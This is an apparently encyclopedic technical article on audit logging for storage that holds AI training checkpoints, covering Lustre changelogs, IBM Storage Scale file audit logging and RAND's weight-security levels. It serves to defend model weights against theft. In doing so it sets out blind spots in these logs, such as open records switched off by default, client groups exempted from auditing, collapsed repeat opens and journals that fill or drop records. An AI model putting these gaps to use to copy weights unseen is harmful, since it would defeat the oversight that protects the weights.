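# Access logs on the storage that holds AI training checkpoints

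## How training checkpoints are stored and read, and what an access log can record

An access log on checkpoint storage records who opened or fetched the files that hold an AI model, and when. Training a large model adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has the model. Training software saves the weights at intervals so that a hardware failure does not wipe out weeks of work. Each saved state is called a checkpoint, and it usually also includes the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

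Copying a checkpoint leaves the original unchanged, so a company that later suspects a theft will find no file missing and must rely on records of reads, if its storage system kept any. Such a theft is serious because the weights are most of what a thief needs to run the model. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, the thief would also need only computing power and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

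A checkpoint of a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, or weights, might take up 14 TB. It holds 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight itself, 4 for a full-precision copy, and 8 for two values that the optimizer keeps. The training software splits the checkpoint into 1,000 files, or shards, of 14 GB, each covering a billion parameters. Running the finished model requires only the 2-byte weights, which can be exported separately as 2 TB of data, in this example in 200 files of 10 GB.

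A thief who doesn't plan to continue the training therefore needs only one seventh of the checkpoint. The thief may need to take even less off site, because models work tolerably well with 4 bits per weight. RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief will keep no more than that, which is 500 GB in the example. But the thief would normally reduce the weights to 4 bits after reading them, so the storage system would still have served the full 2 TB.

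### The path of a read on a parallel file system

Thousands of machines may write or read a checkpoint at once, which is more than a single file server can handle. Operators of training clusters therefore use parallel file systems from supercomputing, such as Lustre and IBM Storage Scale (formerly GPFS), which spread each file over many servers. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in a draft publication that supercomputing has strongly influenced the architecture of AI data centres.

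Suppose a program loads one shard from a Lustre file system. When the program opens the file by its path, the operating system on its machine, the client, can write the first access record, which is a log entry of which identity performed which operation on which file, and when. The client then sends the request to the metadata server, which looks up the path, checks whether the user may read the file, and returns a map of the data servers that hold its pieces. The metadata server can write a second record. Most file system logs stop there, so they show that the file was opened but not what the client then read.

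Once the client has the map, it fetches the file's pieces directly from the data servers, without going through the metadata server. *Understanding and Measuring I/O Performance* (Lockwood, 2022), a tutorial on testing such systems, shows the simplest case, in which a 4 MiB file is cut into four 1 MiB pieces, one on each of four servers. A data server could log how many bytes it sent and to which machine. However, the requests it receives identify a range of bytes in a numbered object and don't include the path, so somebody would have to match the numbers to file names afterwards. When the program has finished, the client reports to the metadata server that the file has been closed.

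Even a complete count of the bytes the data servers send can be lower than the amount programs have read, because the client keeps recently used data in its own memory and serves repeat reads from there. In one of Lockwood's tests, four machines appeared to read at about 500 GB a second from a file system rated at 120 GB a second, because the data had stayed in their memory since they wrote it. When he had each process read what a different machine had written, the rate fell to about 30 GB a second. Caching is more of a problem for detecting theft when the thief works on a machine that has just loaded the weights for a legitimate job. A machine that has never handled the weights must get them from the servers at least once.

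In IBM Storage Scale, the machines that mount the file system do much of the metadata work themselves, so file opens can be recorded on those machines rather than on a separate metadata server.

### The path of a read in an object store

An object store, of which Amazon S3 is the best known, holds whole objects, each under a key that looks much like a file path. Clients write and fetch objects through web requests instead of opening them as files. To fetch one of the 10 GB export files, a program sends a request with the object's key and a signature made with the caller's credentials. A web front end verifies the signature and checks whether the access rules allow the operation. It returns a status code for success or refusal and, if the request is allowed, streams back the data from the storage machines behind it.

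Every read from outside passes through this front end, which handles the object's name, the caller's identity and the volume of data together. A parallel file system has no such single point. The drawback is that the front end generates more records, because download software commonly fetches a large object in parts, and each part is a separate request. With parts of 100 MB, one export file takes 100 requests and the whole export takes 20,000, while a parallel file system might log 200 opens for the same export.

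### What an access record should answer

An investigator will want to learn six things from an access record: who read the data, which file they read, when, from which machine, how much they read, and whether the attempt succeeded. Each of the places described above can record the time, but they differ on the other five. The table shows what each place can record, though actual products often record less.

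| Place | Who | Which file | From which machine | How much | Whether it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Local user and process | Path | The client itself | Yes, if it logs reads as well as opens | Yes |
| Metadata server | User number sent by the client | Path or file identifier | Client's network address | No | The open only |
| Data servers | Usually not | Internal object number | Client's network address | Bytes sent, without repeat reads from client memory | Each transfer |
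| Web front end | Credentials that signed the request | Key | Network address, perhaps of an intermediary | Bytes sent | Status code |

The client's log can fill every column of the table, but the client is also the machine that an intruder is most likely to control, and anyone with administrator rights on it can usually alter its log. An intruder who controls the client may also be able to put a false user number in the metadata server's log, because the server commonly accepts the number that the client sends unless the operator has set up stronger authentication.

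It is hard to tell from an access log who read a checkpoint, even when the machine reports accurately. Software does most of the reading, and it runs under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a named person. If forty engineers can start jobs under one such account, a log entry with that account's name only narrows the possibilities to those forty people. Refused attempts are also worth logging, since someone looking for the weights may try several directories before finding one they can open.

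### Who reads checkpoints legitimately

The training job itself reads the most checkpoint data. After a failure it restarts from the last checkpoint, and many machines load the 1,000 shards at once, 14 TB in all. Lockwood reports a test in which 1,382 machines read from a Lustre file system at about 4 TB a second. The example checkpoint would load in under four seconds at that rate, though such a benchmark represents the best case. The number of opens is less predictable than the volume. A job that trains several copies of the model side by side may open every shard once for each copy, or open each shard once and send the contents to the other copies over the network.

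Evaluation jobs, which test the model, need the weights but not the optimizer's values. If they work from the training checkpoint and its format allows partial reads, they open all 1,000 shards and read 2 GB from each. Conversion for deployment reads the weights in the same way and writes the 2 TB export, which the machines that serve the model to users load whenever they start. The export is a second set of files that someone could steal, often kept in another storage system with its own log. Backup software runs on a schedule under an authorized account and reads every file in full, so its activity resembles theft more closely than that of any other legitimate reader.

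RAND assumes that the size of frontier models, which reaches terabytes, makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. This is plausible at the edge of a data centre, where 2 TB going out to an unfamiliar address should stand out. The argument is weaker on the storage system inside, because an ordinary restart reads seven times as much data as a thief would need. The time needed to copy the data does not help the defender much either, since a single machine with the same 200-gigabit network connection as Lockwood's test machines could in principle read the whole export in 80 seconds.

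### What RAND asks of weight storage

RAND's 2024 report lists urgent measures for frontier AI companies, one of which is to bring all copies of the weights together on a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems. RAND judged most of the listed measures feasible within about a year, and found that the companies had not yet implemented them comprehensively. One reason to centralise the weights is that an access log covers only the storage on which it runs, so it would miss any access to a forgotten copy on an unmonitored server. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expects the practice to decline.

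The report sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system should withstand, and calls for logging from the first. Level 1, against amateurs, requires a log of the account and time of each access to the weights or to the storage unit that contains them. These fields cover two of the six questions, and the log need not identify the file, because logging access to the storage unit is enough. Level 2 is meant to stop professional hackers looking for an easy target, but not employees. It requires the organisation to record every sensitive interaction, including direct access to the weights, in a store where entries can be added but not edited. The organisation must also either prevent stray copies of the weights on its network or search for them regularly.

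RAND's Level 3 requires the weights to be stored in a small number of centrally managed places. Making a full copy requires approval from several people and leaves a record. Staff review a sample of interactions by hand, while software looks for anomalies such as a sharp rise in throughput. RAND also suggests a decoy, a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm if anyone accesses it, but warns that many experts think decoys are ineffective.

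The most important rule at this level bars even authorised users from reading the weights directly and requires them to work through interfaces that make copying difficult. If a company followed this rule, its access log would be far easier to interpret, because any read of a shard by a person would be an incident. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows break the rule. For example, popular software for debugging and for research into how models work internally needs full access. As long as researchers use such software on the stored files, the log will mix their reads with any improper ones.

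At level 4, which is meant to protect against the intelligence services of capable states, the logs themselves need hardware protection. For example, they can be sent over a one-way link to a separate network with no other connection. Monitoring software must also be able to assign every communication to one of a few well-understood uses and raise an alert for anything else.

RAND drew these benchmarks largely from interviews with 32 experts and does not present them as a standard. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed increasingly about the levels above. They therefore nearly all agreed that a company should log access to its weights in a form nobody can edit. They disagreed about how much more it would take to stop a determined state. Some thought level 3 was sufficient against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable attackers.

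RAND has since kept to this position. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) keep the five levels as "weight security levels" and contrast weights with the know-how behind them, which is scattered across code, documents and people's heads. They write that weights can be centralised on secured servers and exist as concrete files in well-defined places with specific patterns of access. Monitoring depends on these patterns, because a log is of little use unless normal reading follows a recognisable pattern. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* likewise recommends treating the systems that store checkpoints as high-privilege, with strong access controls.

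A separate RAND table of controls for model weights recommends isolated storage, a central inventory of models in production, regular backups, and secure servers instead of local devices, but it has no entry for recording reads. The omission fits poorly with the advice on backups, since each backup is another complete copy that someone could read.

In 2024 RAND considered security level 5, meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, out of reach. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities at that level, with strict partitioning and one-way data links. It argues that they can be built today with proven technology, if operators accept limited connectivity and fixed software. The proposal covers facilities for running trained models, not the clusters where training jobs write checkpoints and read them back in thousands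 of shards.

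## Lustre changelogs

A changelog is a journal in which a Lustre metadata server records events such as the creation, renaming and deletion of files. It can also record when files are opened, which an investigator of stolen weights would need to know, but only if an administrator has turned on the record types for this. Lustre keeps file names and permissions on storage volumes called metadata targets, or MDTs, and each MDT has its own changelog. A small file system has a single MDT, while a large one may spread its directories over several.

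Lustre works equally well without a changelog, as Degremont (2021) explained in *Lustre log question(s)* to a user who thought Lustre needed it to recover from a crash. Lustre has other mechanisms for crash recovery. The changelog never holds the contents of files and is an aid for administrators, so the operator of a training cluster may never have switched it on.

### From mirroring to auditing

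Lustre's developers first built changelogs so that other systems could keep up with changes to the file system. The original design document, Lustre Wiki's *Architecture*, gives as examples a backup server that replays the journal to stay identical to the main server, and an external database that uses the journal to stay in sync with the file system.

The same document describes plans for auditing. In its example, one user opens, reads and deletes a file, another tries to open a file without permission, and the journal contains all four events. The early releases did not include this part. In an older version of the code, shown in a change by Dilger, a comment marks the record type for opening a file as "not currently used". According to another comment, Lustre may record the closing of a file only when its modification time has changed. A program that only read a file was therefore not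 recorded in the journal.

Sanderson (2017), at the Australian National University, asked on a Lustre mailing list why changelog records did not include the user ID, which the client already sent to the metadata server. He had hoped to add it to existing records, but found in tests that a program could open, read, write and close a file without producing any. Andreas Dilger, then Lustre's principal architect at Intel, replied that he had expected auditing to add too much overhead. He thought the overhead would be reasonable if Lustre wrote one record for each user who opened a given file, because even a job with many processes would then produce only one. Lustre later adopted a version of this rule, which limits what can be proved about checkpoints from the changelog.

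In October of that year, *Lustre Audit with Changelogs* (Buisson, 2017) presented ten patches under the issue number LU-9727. Buisson, who worked for the storage company DDN, had written the first patch with the Australian university. It made room in the record format for extra fields. Two more patches added the user and group numbers and the client's network identifier. Sanderson had been inclined to leave out the network identifier for fear of the overhead. Four patches created records for opening a file, closing it, reading its extended attributes (labels attached to the file) and trying to open it without permission. The last three kept the journal small by limiting repeated records and letting an administrator exclude groups of clients.

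Buisson weighed this approach against the audit log of SELinux, a security system in the Linux kernel. SELinux had a proven log, but it ran on each client, so somebody had to collect and merge the logs from every machine. The changelog was already in one place, and it was transactional, meaning the server saves a change and its record together or not at all. It lacked some of the information an auditor needs, which the patches were meant to supply. The changelog also helps defenders because an intruder who controls only an ordinary client cannot alter it.

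Lustre's *Operations Manual* documents auditing with changelogs as a feature of version 2.11 and later. It illustrates the feature with a hospital that needs to know which doctors opened, or tried to open, a given patient's record.

### How records enter and leave the journal

An administrator turns on the changelog by registering a reader, a program that collects the records. The registration command runs on the metadata server and returns an identifier such as cl1. From then on, the server writes a record for every operation whose type is listed in the changelog mask.

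The reader runs on a client of the file system. *Distributed Lustre activity tracking* (Doreau, 2015) describes the reader's work as a loop. The reader specifies an MDT and the number of the first record it wants, then receives and processes the records one at a time. It acknowledges them, individually or in batches, under its own identifier. At the end of the journal, it closes the connection and may start again. A later patch by Doreau, discussed in Brown's message on *lustre* (2018), gave each MDT's journal a device file on the client, so programs can read it without Lustre's own library.

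The server deletes a record once every registered reader has acknowledged it. If a database tool has acknowledged everything up to record 900 and an audit tool everything up to record 400, the server keeps all records from 401 onwards. Removing a reader's registration has the same effect as acknowledging every record on its behalf.

A changelog is therefore a queue that deletes records in normal operation, so it cannot by itself meet RAND's level 2 requirement for a log that lets entries be added but not edited. The audit reader has to copy each record to a log that meets the requirement before acknowledging it. If it acknowledges a record and then crashes before saving it, the record may be lost. Buisson proposed using dedicated client machines to read the journal and move the records elsewhere for analysis, and named an audit-specific reader as the next step, so the patches did not include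 one.

Pershin's patch to *lustre* (2021) made it easier to run an audit reader alongside other readers. An administrator can give a reader a recognisable name and its own mask, but only when registering it. The server combines its own mask with those of all the readers to decide what to record. An audit tool can therefore request records of file opens itself instead of depending on a server-wide setting chosen for another purpose.

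### The fields of a record

The LU-9727 work includes a sample record of a denied open, which Buisson's patch to *lustre* (2019) reproduces. The table lists the record's fields in order.

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `4` | Number of the record in this MDT's journal |
| `24NOPEN` | Type of operation, as a number and a short name: a denied open |
| `15:45:44.947406626` | Time of day, to the nanosecond |
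| `2017.08.31` | Date |
| `0x2` | Flags whose meaning depends on the type of operation |
| `t=[0x200000402:0x1:0x0]` | Target: the file's identifier |
| `ef=0xf` | Extended flags, for the extra fields that LU-9727 introduced |
| `u=500:500` | User number and group number |
| `nid=10.128.11.158@tcp` | Client's network identifier: its address and the type of network |
| `m=-w-` | Requested access: writing, but not reading or executing |

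This record shows that user 500 of group 500 tried to open a file for writing from the machine at 10.128.11.158, and the server refused. Someone who tried to read a checkpoint without permission would leave a record with the mode `r--`. An investigator can answer all six questions from the record except how much the user read, which does not apply to a refused attempt. Records of successful opens have no field for the amount read.

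The file identifier is the least convenient of these fields because it is a number, not a path. Records of a file's creation end with the parent directory's identifier and the new file's name, such as `chloe.jpg` in one of the manual's samples, but the sample records of files being opened include neither.

Some of the manual's sample records also include a job identifier, such as `cp.500` for a copy command that user 500 ran. Doreau and Intel added this field to the record format in Lustre 2.7. With suitable settings, it holds the job number assigned by a scheduler such as Slurm. That could help when forty engineers share one service account, because the scheduler usually records who submitted each job. However, the client reads the number from the environment of the user's own process, so the number is evidence of who was responsible but not proof. Lustre does not collect job identifiers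 by default, according to the September 2025 edition of its manual, which covers the 2.x releases. The manual's sample open records do not include the field, so a site should check that its own open records do before relying on it.

### What a read of one shard leaves

Suppose an evaluation job runs under user number 2001 and loads one of the 14 GB shards of the example checkpoint. With open records switched on, the metadata server would write a line like this one, in which the values are invented:

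`48213 10OPEN 09:14:02.318804512 2026.03.11 0x1 t=[0x200004a31:0x1f3:0x0] ef=0x7 u=2001:2001 nid=10.0.4.17@tcp m=r--`

When the job closes the file, the server adds a record of type CLOSE for the same file. In a test by Buisson, reading 10,000 files likewise added 20,000 records to the journal. A program that read all 1,000 shards once would leave about 2,000 records, and one that read the 200 files of the finished model would leave about 400. The evaluation job's records would look the same whether it had read only the weights in the shard or the whole shard.

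By default, Lustre does not record opens, denied opens, reads of extended attributes, or changes of access time, according to the September 2025 manual. The 2019 patch also leaves denied opens off by default. If a site registered a changelog reader for a database or a mirror and never changed the changelog mask, its journal contains creations and deletions but no reads.

CLOSE records are on by default, which could mislead an investigator who finds many of them. Older code wrote them only for files that had changed, and LU-9727 added them for files whose opening Lustre had recorded. If the mask excludes opens, a program that only reads a file should therefore leave no CLOSE record either.

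The manual suggests recording all event types for a full audit. Successful and denied opens are the most useful for defending weights. Changes in access time are unreliable evidence of reading because, according to the design document, Lustre updates access times lazily and reads from data in a client's memory may not reach the server. Reads of extended attributes don't access a file's contents. The manual warns that recording opens may reduce performance, because the server then has to write to disk whenever somebody opens a file to read it.

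The command in the manual sets the mask on the running server, but Lustre loses this setting at the next restart unless the administrator also stores it permanently. Lustre would then stop recording file opens without any error message. The mask that a reader can set under Pershin's patch survives a restart because Lustre stores it on disk with the reader's registration.

### Repeated opens

Lustre writes one open record for each combination of user, group, file and access mode, and no more until that user has closed the file. It also records only the last close. Lustre does this because a parallel job may open the same file thousands of times, according to the manual and to Dilger in 2017.

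Suppose 500 machines restart a training job under user number 2001 and all load the same shard at about the same time. The journal gets one open record, with the address of the machine whose request arrived first, and one close record when the last machine has finished. It omits the other 499 addresses, and would also omit the address of any other machine where a process under the same account read the shard in that interval. If each machine instead closes the shard before the next opens it, the same restart produces 500 pairs of records. The number of records is therefore a poor measure of how many machines read a file, and a machine whose address is missing may still have opened it.

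The manual claims that this rule does not significantly affect the audit information. That is fair for the hospital, where each doctor has an account and one record per doctor is enough. It is much less convincing for checkpoints, which software reads under service accounts that many people share. The interval also varies widely: a restart may keep a shard open for seconds or minutes, but a program that serves the model to users might keep its files open for weeks. Operators can reduce the problem by giving training, evaluation, conversion and backup separate accounts, since Lustre applies the rule per account.

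For denied opens, Lustre instead writes at most one record per user and file in each interval. The interval is 60 seconds by default in the September 2025 manual, and an administrator can change it. A program that tries the same shard a hundred times in a minute leaves one record, but the limit hardly hides someone searching for files they can open, because trying each of the 1,000 shards once still leaves 1,000 records.

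### Groups of clients that leave no records

A nodemap is a named group of clients, defined by their network addresses, for which Lustre can translate user IDs and apply restrictions. Operations by clients in the group can produce changelog records only if the nodemap's `audit_mode` setting is 1. Setting it to 0 prevents these records, whatever the mask contains. The September 2025 manual gives 1 as the default, both for new nodemaps and for the built-in one that covers all remaining clients.

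The manual recommends the value 0 for machines that would otherwise flood the changelog, such as backup machines and those that move old files to an archive. This advice is risky for checkpoint storage because a complete copy of the weights routinely passes through a backup machine. With the setting at 0, the changelog would record neither the nightly backup nor a theft from the same machine. A defender could leave the setting at 1 and filter out the expected backup reads later, but the changelog would be longer. An administrator changes the setting on Lustre's management server, so an attacker who controls only a client cannot switch off its records.

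Lustre 2.17.0 became generally available in late 2025, according to OpenSFS's *Community Release Update* (2026). It introduced dynamic nodemaps, which Lustre's release announcement describes as a way to support more sophisticated sharing of one file system among several tenants. A cluster that uses dynamic nodemaps may have many more groups, and a review of the audit settings has to include them all.

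### From file identifiers to path names

To learn which shard an open record refers to, an investigator has to turn the file identifier into a path. Lustre has a command for this. Each file has a hidden attribute containing its name and the identifier of its parent directory, and the command follows the parents up to the top of the file system. Lustre does not reuse identifiers, so an old record can't point to a newer file.

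But the lookup uses the current state of the file system, and checkpoints are soon deleted. If a training job saves a checkpoint every hour and keeps only the last five, the shards somebody read on Monday are gone by Tuesday, and their identifiers no longer resolve to a path. If somebody has renamed or moved a file since it was read, the command returns its current path, not the one it had at the time. This happens regularly with software that writes a checkpoint under a temporary name and renames it once the write is complete.

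To work out which path an identifier had at a given time, an operator can keep the records of creation, renaming and deletion together with the open records. According to the September 2025 manual, these records are on by default and include names and parent directories. The design document required that records allow path names to be reconstructed. This method works only if the archive goes back to the creation of the file and of the directories above it, so an operator who turns on auditing for an existing file system should also save a list of all current files with their identifiers. A simpler method is to look up each path as soon as the open record arrives, though this can still fail for files that exist only briefly.

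Lustre Wiki's release notes for 2.17.0, titled *Lustre 2.17.0 Changelog*, list support for encrypted file names in changelogs. They also list an extension of the lookup command to the numbered objects on the data servers, which should make it easier to match traffic on those servers to files. The same notes mention a program that reads a separate access log on the data servers, so Lustre has at least the beginnings of a record of reads.

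### When a reader stops or the journal fills

The server keeps each record until every reader has acknowledged it, so the journal grows without limit if one reader stops working. The design document raised the question of whether the server should then cut that reader off or keep recording forever.

The second choice led to an outage at the University of Cambridge, whose storage also serves the UK's national AI research computers. Dawes (2025), in *Recent Developments and Lessons from Lustre at the University of Cambridge*, describes a metadata server that reported too little space to store the record of a newly created file, although the MDT had about 1 TB free. The MDT then would not mount normally. The software that supervises the servers treated the long wait as a failure and shut the server down, which interrupted the other file systems on it. The staff considered deleting the journal's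 internal files by hand, but eventually mounted the MDT overnight with an option that skips the recovery of client connections. They found an enormous backlog of records and cleared it with the ordinary command.

Dawes puts the backlog at about 400 billion records and the limit in Lustre 2.12 at 420 billion, which would take up about 200 GB. These figures can't all be right, since they leave about half a byte per record, and the record counts are probably far too high. Even so, the cause is clear enough. The journal had reached its maximum number of entries while the disk still had room, so an operator who monitors only free disk space would have had no warning.

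When the journal is almost full, Lustre can also deregister readers that have been idle for too long. Faccini added this clean-up function in *LU-7340 mdd*, but it made metadata servers unstable, and Hammond's *Revert "LU-7340 mdd"* removed it from one branch of the code. In *LU-10680 mdd*, Faccini fixed a deadlock in the function and noted that it was no longer on by default. Dawes, whose servers had reached version 2.12, tells administrators to make sure that the clean-up setting, `changelog_gc`, is 1. He also recommends monitoring the journal for unexpected growth, and thinks that two later fixes may have solved Cambridge's problem.

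If the audit reader stops, the clean-up may cause the server to delete records the reader has not yet collected, because removing a reader counts as acknowledging every record on its behalf. With the clean-up off, the records stay, but the journal may fill up. New records will then be missing, and the file system itself may fail. It is safer to detect early that the audit reader has stopped. The metadata server can list each registered reader with the number of the last record it acknowledged and the seconds it has been idle. An alert after a few idle minutes would leave plenty of time to restart the reader.

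A full journal could also cause less visible losses. The 2.17.0 release notes list a fix for a fault in which a reader might skip records after the server ran out of space while writing one. Other fixes in that release concern the estimate of the journal's size, crashes in the changelog code, and the effect of changelogs on the speed of metadata servers. Lustre Wiki's *Lustre 2.18.0 Changelog* was still an early draft with no fixes listed in June 2026. On versions before 2.17.0, the archive is worth checking for gaps. Record numbers in the manual's samples rise by one each time, so a jump in the archive would suggest missing records.

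### Several metadata servers

Lustre has supported several metadata servers in one file system since version 2.4. Each metadata target (MDT) numbers its own records, and according to the design document, Lustre will not combine the journals. The commands that register a reader and set the mask also apply to one MDT at a time.

If the directory with the 1,000 shards is spread evenly over four MDTs, a complete copy leaves about 250 OPEN records in each changelog. If the administrator forgot to set the mask on one MDT, the other three changelogs would together contain about 750 OPEN records, and an investigator might conclude that the thief had taken only part of the model.

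Doreau, who worked at the French research organisation CEA, wrote LCAP, a program that combines the journals. It registers as an ordinary reader with each MDT, loads the records into memory as fast as it can, and passes them on to other programs, which form groups. LCAP delivers every record to every group, but divides the records among the members within each group so several machines can share the work. It acknowledges a record to Lustre only after all the groups have acknowledged it.

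LCAP keeps no copy of the records on disk, because any record it has not acknowledged is still on the MDT. After a crash, LCAP can fetch those records again. A program that reads from LCAP may therefore receive a record twice but should not miss one, which Doreau calls at-least-once delivery. An audit archive can discard duplicates by comparing the MDT and record number.

Two of LCAP's options would damage an audit trail. A program can connect as a temporary reader, which receives only the records that arrive while it is connected, so an audit program using this option would miss everything that happened while it restarted. LCAP can also drop pairs of records that cancel each other out, such as the creation and deletion of the same file. This saves work for a database that needs only the file system's current state, but an audit archive would lose the names of deleted checkpoints, and auditors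 could no longer tell which files the remaining open records refer to.

The combined stream also has no exact order, because its timestamps come from different servers whose clocks may disagree slightly. The design document calls a strict order across all servers unnecessary, since most operations involve only one of them. Small clock differences hardly matter for a copy that takes minutes, but they matter more when an investigator wants to know whether a read on one server came just before or just after a permission change on another.

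## File audit logging in IBM Storage Scale (GPFS)

File audit logging in IBM Storage Scale records who opened, changed or deleted a file. Administrators turn it on separately for each file system. By default it records every type of event it supports, including opens, which Lustre's changelog omits unless configured to include them. Each record normally contains the file's path, so an investigator can tell which shard a program opened even if the training job has since deleted it. Older documents call the product by its former name, Spectrum Scale.

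### From a file operation to a log entry

Each machine in a Storage Scale cluster, which IBM calls a node, runs the file system's daemon, a background program. The nodes do much of the metadata work, so auditing takes place on them too. According to IBM's *Introduction to file audit logging*, the node that serves a file operation generates a record of it, called a lightweight event. The node writes the event to a log file in the audit fileset as JSON, a text format with named values. A fileset is a directory tree that administrators can manage separately from the rest of the file system.

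In Storage Scale, each machine that mounts the file system produces its own events. If 500 machines restart a training job and all load the same shard, the log should contain 500 open records, each with a different node name, whereas Lustre might write a single open record with one machine's address. If another machine opened the shard under the same account during the restart, that machine would also appear in the Storage Scale log.

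In Storage Scale, audit records come from the node that opened the file, whereas in Lustre they come from a separate metadata server. If an intruder has full control of a Storage Scale node, its records from after the break-in are therefore less trustworthy than those of other nodes.

Each node usually writes to its own log file. The files are all in one fileset, so the operator doesn't have to collect logs from every client, as Buisson complained SELinux requires. An investigator who wants a single timeline still has to merge the files. The nodes' clocks may differ slightly, and IBM's sample record gives the time only to the second, whereas Lustre gives it to the nanosecond.

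### The message queue before version 5.1.0

An earlier edition of IBM's *Introduction to file audit logging* describes an older, less direct design, in which nodes published their events to a message queue spread over several machines. Programs called consumers then took them from the queue and wrote them to the fileset.

The queue was Apache Kafka, software for passing streams of messages between programs. For version 5.0.5, IBM's *Requirements, limitations, and support for file audit logging* required at least three nodes to hold the queue and three to run ZooKeeper, the software that coordinates them. The same machines could do both jobs. Each queue node needed 20 GB of local disk space for every audited file system. IBM did not support auditing in a stretch cluster, a single cluster spread over separate sites.

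If an administrator turned the queue off and on again, the log could also miss some file activity while the nodes fetched new passwords.

Version 5.1.0 removed the queue and the consumers, so the nodes now write to the fileset themselves. Hannappel, Olson and colleagues (2020) described the change in a talk to users, *Event driven data management and security using Spectrum Scale Clustered Watch Folder*. The removal freed the nodes from running extra Java programs and lifted the restriction on stretch clusters. The design appears unchanged since then. The contents list of IBM's version 6.0.1 documentation, *STXKQY_6.0.1*, includes pages on the event producers and the audit fileset but none on a queue or consumers for file audit logging.

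The upgrade may also have left a gap in the logs, because the command that removes the queue disables auditing, deletes the queue's configuration, and then enables auditing again. File operations while auditing was off presumably left no records, so an investigator with logs from that period needs to know when the site upgraded.

### Which events the log records

| Event | What produces it |
|---|---|
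| `OPEN` | Opening a file or directory for reading, writing or creation |
| `CLOSE` | Closing a file |
| `CREATE` | Creating a file or directory |
| `RENAME` | Renaming a file or directory |
| `UNLINK` | Deleting a file, or one of several names for it |
| `RMDIR` | Removing a directory |
| `ACLCHANGE` | Changing permissions or ownership |
| `XATTRCHANGE` | Changing extended attributes |
| `GPFSATTRCHANGE` | Changing Storage Scale's own attributes, such as whether a file is immutable |
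| `ACCESS_DENIED` | Trying an operation without permission (since 5.1.0) |

The list has no event for reading, so an investigator has to infer reads from opens, but programs also open files for other reasons. IBM's *File audit logging events' descriptions* gives as examples of `OPEN` a command that displays a file's attributes and a policy rule that lists files. Storage Scale's policy engine scans a file system and selects files by rules, such as all files that nobody has used for a month. Hannappel and colleagues describe how DESY, a German research centre, ran such a scan on a schedule to find new data to copy. On a checkpoint file system, such scans may leave `OPEN` records for shards whose contents nobody read. The account and node in these records should help the operator recognise them.

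`ACCESS_DENIED` records have the same fields as other records, plus one for the type of access the user requested, such as read or write. To get these records, an administrator must upgrade the file system's format to 5.1.0 or later and check that the event is enabled. According to Hannappel and colleagues, the event covers only access through POSIX, the standard Unix file interface, so the log may lack refusals that occur through other protocols.

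Administrators can restrict the log to certain events or filesets. In one of the talk's examples, an aerospace company audits only the two filesets that hold classified files. In another, a bank audits everything except two filesets full of temporary files from data-mining programs, which would otherwise flood the log. The bank's approach could be a poor model for a training cluster, because checkpoints are also short-lived files that software reads and writes in bulk, and an administrator might well exclude them as noise. In a third example, a university department records only deletions and refused attempts. On a checkpoint file system, those settings would not record successful reads.

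### The fields of a record

The evaluation job from the Lustre example, which runs under user number 2001, would leave an `OPEN` and a `CLOSE` record for each shard it loads. The table shows the `CLOSE` record for one shard. The values are invented, but the fields are those of version 5.1.0.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `LWE_JSON` | `0.0.3` | Version of the record format |
| `path` | `/gpfs/train/step48000/shard0417` | Path of the file |
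| `clusterName` | `train1` | Cluster where the event took place |
| `nodeName` | `gpu0217` | Node where the event took place |
| `nfsClientIp` | empty | Address of the remote client, for some NFS access |
| `fsName` | `train` | File system |
| `event` | `CLOSE` | Type of event |
| `inode` | `5120417` | Number of the file in the file system |
| `linkCount` | `1` | Number of names the file has |
| `openFlags` | `32768` | Read-only access, with a flag for large files |
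| `poolName` | `system` | Storage pool that holds the file |
| `fileSize` | `14000000000` | Size of the file in bytes |
| `ownerUserId`, `ownerGroupId` | `3001`, `2001` | Owner and group of the file |
| `atime`, `ctime`, `mtime` | three times | Last access, change of status and modification |
| `eventTime` | `2026-03-11_09:14:31+0000` | Time of the event |
| `clientUserId`, `clientGroupId` | `2001`, `2001` | User and group of the process |
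| `processId` | `40822` | Number of the process on its node |
| `permissions` | `200100640` | Permissions of the file |
| `acls`, `xattrs`, `subEvent` | `null`, `null`, `NONE` | Details of certain permission and attribute changes |

Most of these meanings come from IBM's *JSON attributes in file audit logging*. Tick (2022) explained to a user in *permissions in clustered watch folder events* that the permissions field combines the usual Unix permission bits with some special ones. In the example, the last three digits mean that the owner can read and write the file and the group can read it.

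The audit record has no field for the scheduler's job ID, but an operator can compare the node, process ID and time with the scheduler's list of which jobs ran where. This can identify the person behind a shared service account if different people's jobs don't share a node. The records are also easier to use than Lustre's because they include the file's path. If the training software wrote a checkpoint shard under a temporary name, a `RENAME` record contains both the old path and the new one.

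### Whether a record shows the amount read

`fileSize` is the field most likely to mislead an investigator because it gives the size of the file, not the amount a program read. If an evaluation job reads only the 2 GB of weights in a 14 GB shard, the `CLOSE` record shows a `fileSize` of 14 GB. The value is the same if a program copies the whole shard or opens and closes it without reading anything. In `OPEN` records the field is always 0.

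IBM's field list, which dates from version 5.0.3, has no entry for bytes read. The sample `ACCESS_DENIED` record for version 5.1.0 in the slides by Hannappel and colleagues has none either, and they write that such records have the same fields as all others apart from the kind of access. A `CLOSE` record in version 5.1.0 therefore did not show how much a program had read.

IBM has since added this information to a related feature, clustered watch folder, which sends file events to other systems as they happen. IBM Spectrum Scale's *Meaning of new fields in Watchfolder output* (2022) reports a test of the new fields by Hannappel, who works at DESY. He read a file of 155,125 bytes in blocks of 64 KiB. The field `bytesRead` was 0 when the program opened the file, then rose to 65,536, 131,072 and finally 155,125 as it read. Two more fields appeared to give the lowest and highest positions in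 the file that the program had read so far. The documentation did not explain the numbers, so Hannappel asked on a user mailing list whether they were running totals, which would fit the values he found.

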